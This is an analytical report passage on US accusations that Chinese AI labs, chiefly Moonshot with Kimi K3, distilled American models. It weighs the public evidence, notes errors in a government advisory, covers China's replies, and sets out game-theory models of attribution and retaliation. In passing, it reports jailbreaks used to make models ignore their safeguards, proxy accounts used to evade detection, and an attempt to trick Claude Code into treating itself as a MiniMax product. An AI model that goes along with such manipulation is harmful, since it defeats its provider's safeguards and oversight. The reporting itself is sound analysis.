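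When Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's reply and let the model finish it, K3 produced dated technical names for Claude models, including one for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. He notes that real Claude models never give these names when describing themselves, so K3 probably did not learn them from Claude's answers about itself. It could have learned them from public code, since programmers write such names into software that calls Claude, or from saved API responses, which a distiller would have in bulk. Either way, the names refer to Claude models older than Fable, and Moonshot could have obtained the text containing them long before Fable's launch.

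The evidence on style is mixed. The MATS team measured a few verbal habits and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88% of its answers in one test with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for K3. K3 used long dashes in 95% of its answers, close to the 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Sonnet used none. The researchers chose these habits by hand and did not test Fable, so the result does not refute McGuire, who gave no measurements of his own.

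### How strong the public evidence is for each claim

The accusation combines several claims that need different evidence. The table shows how well public evidence supported each one at the end of July, before the NSA, CISA and FBI discussed K3 again in their September advisory.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What weakens it | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 learned from some Claude text | K3's use of Claude's name and technical names; Anthropic's February evidence about Moonshot | Public web pages contain Claude text too | Moderate to strong |
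| Moonshot used Fable's answers | Kratsios's statement; Fable was available in time | No published trace of Fable in K3; no count of exchanges | Weak |
| Moonshot got them by forbidden means | Kratsios's statement; Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies | No accounts or logs; a data seller could have supplied the answers | Weak for Fable, stronger for older Claude models |
| K3 owes its strength to Fable | High scores close to Fable's on some tests | Basic training predates Fable; K3 is on the existing trend | Very weak |
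| The Chinese state was involved | None | Kratsios accused only the company | None |

If Moonshot questioned Fable itself, it almost certainly broke Anthropic's terms, but nobody has publicly shown that it did so.

Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to launch an impressive model, even without a government order. Its backers include the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and according to Quartz it was about to seek new investment at a valuation of up to $50 billion before listing its shares in Hong Kong.

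### Answers to different questions

In much of the argument over K3, each side replied to claims the other had not quite made. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable covertly, but he explicitly accepted ordinary distillation as legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explains that the administration was distinguishing ordinary distillation from industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts or evasive access. Kratsios's charge therefore depends on how Moonshot got Fable's answers, and it would stand even if those answers had barely improved K3.

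Xian and Hancock responded to the stronger claim that Moonshot had made K3 out of Fable. Moonshot's statement to *National Business Daily* was about the source of K3's performance, and the company could truthfully have made it even if it had used a million of Fable's answers to put the finishing touches on K3. The company did not say in any of these replies whether it had questioned Fable, through whose accounts, or what it had done with the answers.

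Officials had encouraged the stronger reading. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property", which would naturally lead readers to assume that distillation explained the rival's success. Bessent warned that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". McGuire, who favours cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power, was more careful, saying that distillation replaces only part of the training process.

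Other critics disputed the word "theft". Shen quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output. The copyright argument would hold even if every fact Kratsios alleged were true. Earlier in July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called it "ironic" that companies train on public data and then restrict others from distilling their models.

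China's Ministry of Commerce made nearly all of these replies on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It cited the short interval between the models' releases and said that the accusation lacked evidence and legal backing. It also called distillation a widely used technique and alleged that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The last claim, if true, supports the complaint of a double standard, but it does not show whether Moonshot used Fable.

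The American companies did little to clear this up. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and condemned "illicit, adversarial distillation" as theft and industrial espionage. Her reply, as SiliconANGLE reports it, addressed the practice in general and added no evidence about K3. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, which left the question about Fable open.

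Anthropic and Moonshot each hold records that could narrow the dispute considerably. Anthropic could state how many Fable exchanges it attributes to Moonshot between 9 June and 16 July, and on what grounds. It could also test whether K3 predicts the answers in those exchanges better than comparable models do, which became easier once Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot could show an auditor when it fixed the data for each stage of refinement and where that data came from. Records showing that all the data was fixed before 9 June would be strong evidence against the Fable accusation.

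## Why governments accuse in public, and how the accused answered

Kratsios's July post about Kimi K3 was one of several public accusations that American officials made in 2026. The White House had issued a memorandum on distillation in April, and the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with their advisory in September. The government could instead have kept quiet or complained to Beijing in private.

### Silence, private protest and public naming

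A government that stays silent can keep watching the culprits. Because they don't know they've been noticed, they keep using the same accounts and methods, and investigators learn more about who they are. But other victims get no warning, and the culprits may conclude that nobody objects.

In a private protest, the accuser can show evidence that it would never publish, and the other government can order a company to stop without appearing to give in. But the other government can also ignore the protest with few consequences, and other targets learn nothing from it.

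A public accusation warns everyone at once, helps a government win over allies and legislators, and makes sanctions easier to impose. But it also reveals something about what the accuser can detect, and it lets outsiders find the accuser's mistakes. People will also expect a punishment, and if none follows, they will take the next accusation less seriously. An accused government that has publicly denied the conduct may find it harder to stop quietly, because a sudden change could look like a confession.

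*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) groups the considerations behind a public accusation under four headings: the intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical context and what the government will do afterwards. In the distillation dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI had already named three Chinese companies and described how they traced them, so officials revealed less by repeating the charge. The severity was hard to judge without knowing how much distillation had helped the Chinese companies. The United States and China were also preparing for summits, and officials had not settled on a punishment.

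The culprit can also choose whether to admit responsibility. In *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018), Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski study why some attackers do. A state that hacks to coerce has to let the victim know who is responsible, but it can do so privately while denying everything in public. An attacker who only wants training data gains nothing from an admission, so one would expect silence or denial from a guilty company as well as an innocent one.

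### The April memorandum

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The formal American accusation came on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies.

Kratsios blamed "foreign entities", principally based in China, for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He said they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted by Asia Times, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also accepted that the resulting models fall short of the originals and perform comparably only on selected benchmarks. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he warned that developers who build on "such fragile foundations"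 should have little confidence in their own models. This warning might also put off those developers' customers.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the government committed to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, working with them on best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last commitment pointed towards punishment, and it specified no action.

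The government also made accusations in private. On 24 April, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Reuters obtained the cable to the diplomats, so the private warnings became public almost at once.

The Next Web noted that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi on 14 May. The September advisory also came before a meeting the two governments had planned for later that month. An accusation before a summit could give the president something to bargain with, and leaving the penalties undecided preserves that leverage. Officials who feared he would concede too much might also have wanted to make a lenient deal embarrassing.

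The timing is weak evidence for either motive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its bill on model theft the day before the memorandum, so the subject was already on Washington's agenda. The July accusation came six days after the release of K3 and about two months before the next summit. With at least two summits in five months, some accusations would have come shortly before one by chance.

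### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A on 8 September in the format they use for warnings about hackers. Two days later, WaterISAC, which shares security alerts with water utilities, passed it on in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic had already publicly accused the first four, but the public accusations against StepFun and Z.AI were new. The agencies listed American models that each company had allegedly distilled, 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot. Moonshot's list includes Claude Fable 5, from which the company allegedly took "significant" data to train K3. The agencies also described what the companies wanted the data for, from legal tasks to software engineering.

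Some of the allegations concern methods that a single provider would struggle to detect. The agencies say the companies switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code to develop its own software, which is ordinary use by a barred customer unless MiniMax also trained models on the results.

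The agencies did not show how they knew any of this. In the charges against DeepSeek and Moonshot, the only footnote cites DeepSeek's technical report, for a training cost that the agencies call misleading. Details about which data was used for which model suggest a source inside the companies, and protecting that source would be a good reason for secrecy. But the agencies could also have inferred how the data was used from the wording of the prompts, and readers cannot tell which.

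The agencies went further than the evidence when they called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' development, citing the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. Scale is a poor measure of how much the data improved the models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, had acknowledged in April that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any specific laboratory, and the advisory added no measurements that would change this.

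### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from the 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the listed American models did not exist by then, so their outputs could not have helped to train the original versions of V3 and R1.

DeepSeek later updated both models, with releases including V3-0324 on 24 March 2025 and R1-0528 on 28 May. The table shows the earliest update that could have used each American model.

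| American model | Release | Next release of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
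| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

Later versions explain part of the problem. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list, although it would have had little time to get GPT-5's answers into V3.1. The explanation does not work for R1, because its last separate update came out before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

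It also doesn't explain the period the agencies gave. "Mid-2025" could include July or, read generously, early August, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. Companies sometimes test unreleased models on public ranking sites under code names, but rarely months before release. The agencies probably meant a period that ran to late 2025, or merged lists from different periods.

The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost has the same problem. They say the figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But the figure is for the original V3, and only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one more model on the list were available early enough to have supplied data for it. DeepSeek had already stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

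The lists contain other slips. OpenAI never sold a "GPT-4 Mini" or a "GPT-4 Nano", and the agencies presumably meant GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Moonshot's list counts one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and by its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models by January 2024 and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from at least mid-2025. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5 or OpenAI's later o3. MiniMax's alleged use of Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model fits the release dates. Although M2 came out in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro in November, MiniMax released an improved version, M2.1, in December.

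Including gpt-oss-20b in Moonshot's list is a different kind of error. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025 under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could train on its answers without a fraudulent account. NVIDIA says it also used the model to generate training data. Using it could not be part of the campaign to extract "restricted proprietary functionalities" that the agencies describe.

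### What the errors change

Because of these errors, the lists are not a reliable record of which answers were used to train which model. Someone seems to have compiled them from notes about what the companies' staff used, without checking each entry against release dates or licences. A lawyer for DeepSeek could easily discredit the claim that GPT-5 helped to train R1, and an official who relied on that claim to put DeepSeek on the Entity List would be basing the decision on an error.

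The errors do little to weaken the general charge. Anthropic and OpenAI based their accusations on their own logs, not on the advisory's lists. Fable was also available before K3's release, so the dates are consistent with the charge that Moonshot used it. In November, after China's denials, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that China's use of distillation was broadening and could undercut American limits on chip exports.

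Errors in a public accusation do more damage to the claims that outsiders cannot check. The charge that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable rests entirely on the agencies' word. Readers can judge how careful the agencies were only by the parts of the accusation that can be checked, and several of those turned out to be careless.

The agencies advise providers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web pointed out that if a provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer will get worse answers without knowing it.

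### China's replies

Chinese officials answered each accusation within days. On 24 April the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American claims "entirely baseless" and a "slanderous smear", according to AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). He also urged the United States to drop its bias and stop "technological coercion", in the words of Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

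After the September advisory, China's foreign and commerce ministries gave different answers on the same day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning of the foreign ministry, who attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's spokesperson defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use to let models learn from each other. The spokesperson also accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data.

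These answers are compatible, since a company can do most of its own research and also train on the output of a rival's model. But neither ministry addressed the main American complaint, which was about false accounts and hidden routes rather than distillation itself.

Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry had not disputed any of the charges against individual companies, the account of how they routed their requests or the claim about shared subscriptions. Stan found no detailed rebuttal from the companies either. The dates would have been an easy place to start, but a company that corrected one detail would invite questions about the others, which a general denial avoids.

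China's commerce ministry also warned of retaliation against sanctions or similar steps, but it did not treat the accusation alone as a reason to retaliate. In July it promised "all necessary measures" in response to actions that caused substantive harm to China's interests. In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. It also said it was willing to hold professional discussions in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to.

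Chinese academics and state media developed the argument further. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that Western researchers also trained models on other companies' outputs. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna learned from text produced by OpenAI's models. The industry largely tolerates academic projects like these, so they are a weaker precedent for a company that sells a competing model. The essay's argument about motive is stronger. A company that has spent billions of dollars on training has an interest in having the government treat cheap imitation as theft.

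Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, object that the advisory "provided no evidence". The agencies gave many details, so the objection is accurate only in the sense that they published nothing an outsider could use to confirm those details.

### Had American companies trained on Chinese models?

In its 27 July reply about K3, China's commerce ministry made its own accusation. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) quotes the claim that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". The ministry prefaced the claim with "it is understood" and named no company.

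CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with a short introduction, notes that the ministry rejected the charge against Chinese companies while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. In CSET's translation, the ministry said the American actions "lack any actual evidence". Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China that printed the Chinese text beside its own translation, has "lack a factual basis", which is closer to the original. Neither version contains a plain denial that any Chinese company had trained on American models.

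The ministry's own accusation is true in substance. NVIDIA's documentation of the training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model released in August 2026, lists text generated with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's R1 produced about 40 billion tokens of material from mathematics competitions. Alibaba's Qwen models, in one case alongside a Mistral model, rewrote or translated about 800 billion tokens of web pages, about 4% of the more than 20 trillion tokens on which NVIDIA trained Nemotron. NVIDIA found that some of its teacher models, which it does not name, included nationalistic narratives in their answers, and it filtered these out.

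Thinking Machines, an American start-up, did something similar on a smaller scale. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the company first trained its Inkling model independently, then used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin refining it. Sequoia, a venture-capital firm with AI investments, wants American developers to be able to legally buy the same kind of help from American companies.

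These cases differ from the ones in the advisory because of the licences. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, and the other Chinese developers also released their weights for wide use, so NVIDIA and Thinking Machines did not need false accounts. The facts therefore support the ministry's view that distillation is ordinary, but not its claim of a double standard on access. In September the ministry made a narrower claim, that some American enterprises had "disclosed" distilling many Chinese models, and NVIDIA's documentation supports this.

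One entry in NVIDIA's list is harder to classify. The company names GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both closed American models, as the source of some data for reinforcement learning on web searches, but does not say on what terms it obtained that data. The models' makers may have agreed to the use, or a supplier may have generated the data under its own contract.

Commentators on both sides also confuse distillation with other uses of Chinese models. The Fudan essay cites Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, as proof that Americans distil Chinese models. Cursor built Composer 2 on the published weights of Kimi K2.5, which is not distillation, and initially promoted it without mentioning Kimi. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a study of NVIDIA's and Alibaba's models, calls such mixed ancestry "provenance entanglement" and notes that some Nemotron models descend from Qwen weights.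 Constantin's November article, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026), described a congressional report on American companies that simply run Chinese models in their products.

If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, American developers who learned from K2.5 may have indirectly picked up some of Claude's abilities. This is also awkward for the accusers, because those developers would have acted lawfully while learning from a model that the US government regards as partly the product of theft.

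### Volt Typhoon

The commerce ministry's counter-accusation had a bolder precedent. In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and its allies exposed a hacking group, Volt Typhoon, that they attributed to the Chinese state. The group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water systems. American officials later concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis or war.

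China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied with three reports in 2024. It claimed that American intelligence agencies and Microsoft had invented Volt Typhoon's link to China to win money from Congress and to protect their surveillance powers. As technical evidence, it pointed to overlaps between the published traces of Volt Typhoon and those of a ransomware gang, Dark Power. Its October report also cited Marble, a leaked CIA tool that can disguise the origin of malicious software.

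This evidence is weak. Criminals and spies can use the same hijacked machines, so overlapping addresses do not show that they are the same people. The CIA could use Marble to make an attack look like someone else's, but the Chinese centre did not show that anyone had used it in this case.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. The American delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning over American support for Taiwan. The report rests on anonymous accounts of ambiguous remarks. If the Americans understood them correctly, China behaved much as Poznansky and Perkoski would predict, acknowledging the intrusions privately to make the target feel the threat while denying them in public.

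The episode gives American officials a reason to discount China's public denials, but it is weak evidence about denials of distillation. The Chinese government would have known what its own hackers had done in Volt Typhoon, but it may not know exactly how a private company obtained its training data, so its denial might be sincere, false or uninformed.

### Why secrecy suits both governments

When the evidence is secret, people have to judge an accusation by how far they trust the accuser. Suppose two readers of the September advisory both start with a 50% belief that the charges are true, and both think there is an 80% chance that the agencies would publish such an advisory if the charges were true. One reader trusts the agencies and sees a 10% chance that they would publish it if the charges were false, so her belief rises to 89%. The other thinks Washington wants a pretext for sanctions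 and puts that chance at 70%, so his belief rises only to 53%.

The dating errors matter mainly to the trusting reader. If they persuade her that the agencies check their claims less carefully than she had assumed, and she raises her 10% to 30%, her belief falls from 89% to 73%. The errors change little for the distrustful reader, who had already learned almost nothing from the advisory.

China's denial is very weak evidence either way, because its government would almost certainly have denied the charges whether or not they were true. The denial does give Chinese readers an official account that fits what they already believe, and the agencies have published nothing that would force them to give it up.

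Each government can therefore tell its own public a flattering story. On the day of the advisory, according to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." He was presenting Chinese success as confirmation of American superiority. Chen and Li present the accusation as confirmation of Chinese success. They quote a Beijing engineering professor, Liu Wei, who attributes the accusations to American anxiety about China's rapid advances, and add that Chinese models had been the most used on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, for 19 weeks in a row.

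Egloff, in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia* (2020), argues that governments and security companies disclose a skewed selection of incidents for political, commercial and legal reasons, and that competing accounts then leave people without a shared understanding of what happened. He wants governments to be more open about how they reach their conclusions, and independent researchers to be better equipped to test them. The distillation dispute fits his description, but researchers have an advantage here because anyone can look up when GPT-5 came out or download K3 and question it. Outsiders have already used such public material to test claims on both sides.

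## Retaliating when the culprit is uncertain: formal models

Governments often have to decide whether to punish a suspected theft before anyone can prove who committed it. Game theorists model such decisions by assuming that a victim has imperfect evidence and may retaliate against the wrong party. Most of this work concerns hacking, but much of the reasoning also applies to a government that suspects a foreign company of distillation.

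### The break-even probability

Suppose a government believes with probability *p* that the accused is guilty. Punishing a guilty party brings it a gain *b*, perhaps because the punishment discourages further thefts. Punishing an innocent party brings it a loss *c*, through reduced trade, counter-sanctions or damaged credibility. Doing nothing brings no gain or loss. Punishment is better on average than doing nothing if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 4 and *c* is 6, the threshold is 0.6.

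The official in the earlier example, who is 76% sure that a company distilled a model by forbidden means, would therefore punish the company. The same official is only 23% sure that the Chinese state directed it, so punishing the state would make sense only if the gain from punishing a guilty government were more than three times the loss from punishing an innocent one.

The threshold is also lower when the official thinks the distillation did more harm, because stopping a more harmful practice is worth more. If distillation contributed little to the rival's model and *b* is only 1, the threshold rises to 0.86. If the official believes the rival's whole success came from distillation and puts *b* at 9, it falls to 0.4. Exaggerating the harm therefore makes weak evidence of guilt look sufficient.

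Fear of looking weak has a similar effect. If doing nothing damages the government's reputation by *n*, punishment becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds (*c* − *n*)/(*b* + *c*). With *n* at 2, the threshold in the first example drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and with *n* above 6 the government would punish the accused whatever the evidence. A public accusation raises *n* because people then expect a punishment. When Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table", he raised *n* for the administration, although nobody had learned anything new about Moonshot's guilt.

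### How a justified response can look unprovoked

The accuser and the accused usually have different evidence. Suppose secret intelligence makes Washington 80% sure that a Chinese company is guilty, while the published evidence supports only 30%. If Washington requires 60% confidence before imposing sanctions, it will consider them justified. Beijing, which sees only the published evidence, may conclude that Washington wanted an excuse to impose them. Washington could say that it has stronger secret evidence, but a government with weak evidence would say the same.

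Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024) distinguishes the three problems in its title. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the adversary did, as when a victim mistakes a subordinate's or ally's act for the leaders' own policy. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how much it trusts you. A dispute over distillation can involve all three.

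Their basic model, the security dilemma, shows how mistrust can produce a conflict that neither side wants. Two players each choose restraint or hostility. A normal player gets 1 if both are restrained and 0 if both are hostile. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it is hostile towards a restrained opponent, and loses *l* if it is restrained towards a hostile one. Some players are "bad" and always choose hostility. A normal player that expects other normal players to show restraint should do the same if the chance of facing a bad player is below (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, that limit is one-third.

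Now suppose that Beijing sees a 25% chance that Washington is a bad player. A bad Washington would impose sanctions 90% of the time, whatever the company had done. A normal one would impose them 70% of the time if the company was guilty and 20% if it was innocent, because the evidence is sometimes misleading. Washington then imposes sanctions. If Beijing knows that the company is guilty, its estimate that Washington is bad rises only to 30% (0.225 out of 0.75), and it remains restrained. If Beijing is certain that the company is innocent, the estimate rises to 60%, and it responds with hostility.

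A government that does not know what its own companies did falls between these cases. If Beijing thinks the company is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the sanctions raise its estimate that Washington is bad to 40%, which is above the limit, so it may retaliate even if Washington acted in good faith on correct evidence. The sanctions should also raise Beijing's estimate that the company is guilty from 50% to 67%. If it investigated and found the company guilty, its estimate that Washington is bad would fall back to 30%. But it might prefer not to investigate, because after a guilty finding it could no longer honestly deny the charge.

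Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when two sides meet repeatedly, they eventually cooperate if both know that a misperception has occurred, but can be trapped in permanent conflict if they don't both know. An earlier one-shot model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had suggested that conflicts between two normal states would be a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in a repeated game such conflicts can remain likely even when misperceptions are extremely rare, because one mistake can have lasting effects. They point to the First World War, when allegations of German atrocities helped escalate the fighting but the German side did not understand this well.

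### Several suspects at once

An accuser often has to choose among several suspects. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this with one defender and any number of potential attackers:

1. Chance may give one of the attackers an opportunity. That attacker knows how much it would gain and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of servers or the style of the code. Each signal is more or less likely depending on who attacked, if anyone did. One of the possible signals is that everything looks normal.
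3. The defender decides which attackers, if any, to retaliate against.

An attacker loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the attacker and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent party. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*, which is the break-even rule with *b* = *y* and *c* = 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.4, the threshold is again 0.6. The defender loses more from being attacked than it can gain by retaliating, so it would always rather prevent the attack.

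Each attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of retaliation that attacking creates. For each signal the defender might see, the attacker multiplies how much attacking raises the signal's probability by the chance that the defender would respond to that signal by retaliating against it, then adds up the results. Only this extra risk deters, so the threat of sanctions gives a Chinese laboratory little reason to stop distilling American models if it expects a 60% chance of sanctions when it distils them and a 50% chance when it does not.

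In equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available given what the others do. The equilibrium includes the defender's beliefs about who is aggressive, because the defender combines them with the signal to decide whom to blame. One attacker's aggression can therefore embolden the others.

In a simple example, a defender punishes a laboratory when the probability that it stole a model reaches 0.6. The suspects are laboratories A and B, and the evidence is twice as likely to appear when B is the thief as when A is. If both steal equally often, the probability that B is the culprit is two-thirds, so the defender punishes B. If A starts stealing four times as often as B, the same evidence implies a probability of only one-third for B and two-thirds for A, so the defender punishes A for what may be B's act. B then runs less risk of punishment and has reason to steal more.

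This process has a limit. If B also takes four times as often, the probabilities return to where they started, because suspicion depends on how aggressive each attacker is compared with the others. Baliga and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium. In it, naturally aggressive attackers still attack more often, but attack rates usually differ less than the attackers' appetites would suggest, because the most aggressive attackers face the most retaliation and the others draw less suspicion.

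A defender who focuses retaliation on the usual suspects therefore makes it safer for others to attack. In MIT News, Wolitzky gives the example of the United States always retaliating against Russia and China first, which he says "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks". If officials assumed that unexplained distillation traffic came from DeepSeek, the best-known suspect, MiniMax or a laboratory outside China would have less to fear.

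Baliga and colleagues also find that an attacker able to plant false evidence would imitate a rival that is aggressive or easy to detect, identify or copy, since the defender would readily believe evidence against such a rival. AI may make imitation easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could help investigators process large amounts of evidence, but could also make attribution harder if attackers used similar tools or copied one another's style.

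### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that whether better attribution deters attackers depends on which kind of error it reduces. A defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or see an attack where there was none. The table lists their results, each with an equivalent from distillation.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Equivalent in distillation |
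|---|---|---|
| Detects more attacks and always identifies the culprit | Strengthens | Finding more campaigns with metadata that leads to a laboratory's staff |
| Detects more attacks and identifies culprits as well as before | Strengthens | Monitoring more traffic with the same accuracy |
| Raises fewer false alarms | Strengthens | No longer flagging companies that are only testing a rival's model |
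| Misses some attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party | Strengthens | Ignoring traffic that would point to the wrong laboratory |
| Detects more attacks, but mainly ones that are hard to attribute | Can weaken | Finding more resellers' traffic without knowing their clients |
| Refines evidence that was already strong enough to act on | Can weaken | Adding a provenance test when the logs already justify sanctions |

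Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the new evidence points to the wrong culprit. In one hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. Evidence that points to Israel is 76% reliable, and evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is always correct. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. Because Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, it stops retaliating against it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more often. The additional Saudi attacks make evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the new equilibrium, evidence against Israel is 67% reliable and evidence against Saudi Arabia is 50% reliable. Both figures are below Iran's threshold, so it never retaliates,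 and both countries attack whenever they can.

Better evidence can weaken deterrence, because when investigators don't find it, they have more reason to doubt that there was an attack. In another example, the United States sees traffic from North Korean servers, which appears in three-quarters of real attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. It retaliates if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked, and in equilibrium North Korea uses a quarter of its opportunities to attack. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks. When they see the traffic without the code, they have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to retaliate and North Korea uses a third of its opportunities to attack.

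The same could happen if officials came to expect a watermark or named researchers in every distillation case. A laboratory that avoided leaving such traces would look more innocent than before anyone checked for them. As Baliga and colleagues point out, the effect depends on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. A secret improvement in detection could only help the defender. American providers have described their detection methods in public, so laboratories know roughly what to avoid.

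These results are not a reason to reject better tests, because for a given number of attacks, better evidence always makes retaliation more accurate. When nuclear-armed states are in a dispute over a practice whose harm is uncertain, having fewer wrongful punishments may justify accepting slightly more distillation.

### Committing to a response in advance

A defender can do better by announcing its response in advance and sticking to it. Baliga and colleagues find that every attacker then attacks less often or equally often, but that the defender should not become harsher after every kind of signal. In their example, a defender without a fixed policy retaliates half the time after either an ambiguous signal or a strong one, and the attacker uses every opportunity. With a fixed policy, the defender never retaliates after the ambiguous signal but does so three-quarters of the time after the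 strong one. The attacker then passes up the half of its opportunities that offer only a small gain. Once attacks are rarer, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, so there is even less reason to retaliate after one. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, the three researchers advise retaliating aggressively when an attack is clearly attributable and holding back when it isn't.

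By this standard, H.R. 8283, the House bill on model theft, would commit the government to acting on the wrong signals, because as introduced it would let officials infer a company's purpose from the pattern of its queries. A rule requiring evidence that leads to a company's own staff, or a positive test with a key fixed in advance, would be closer to what Baliga and colleagues recommend.

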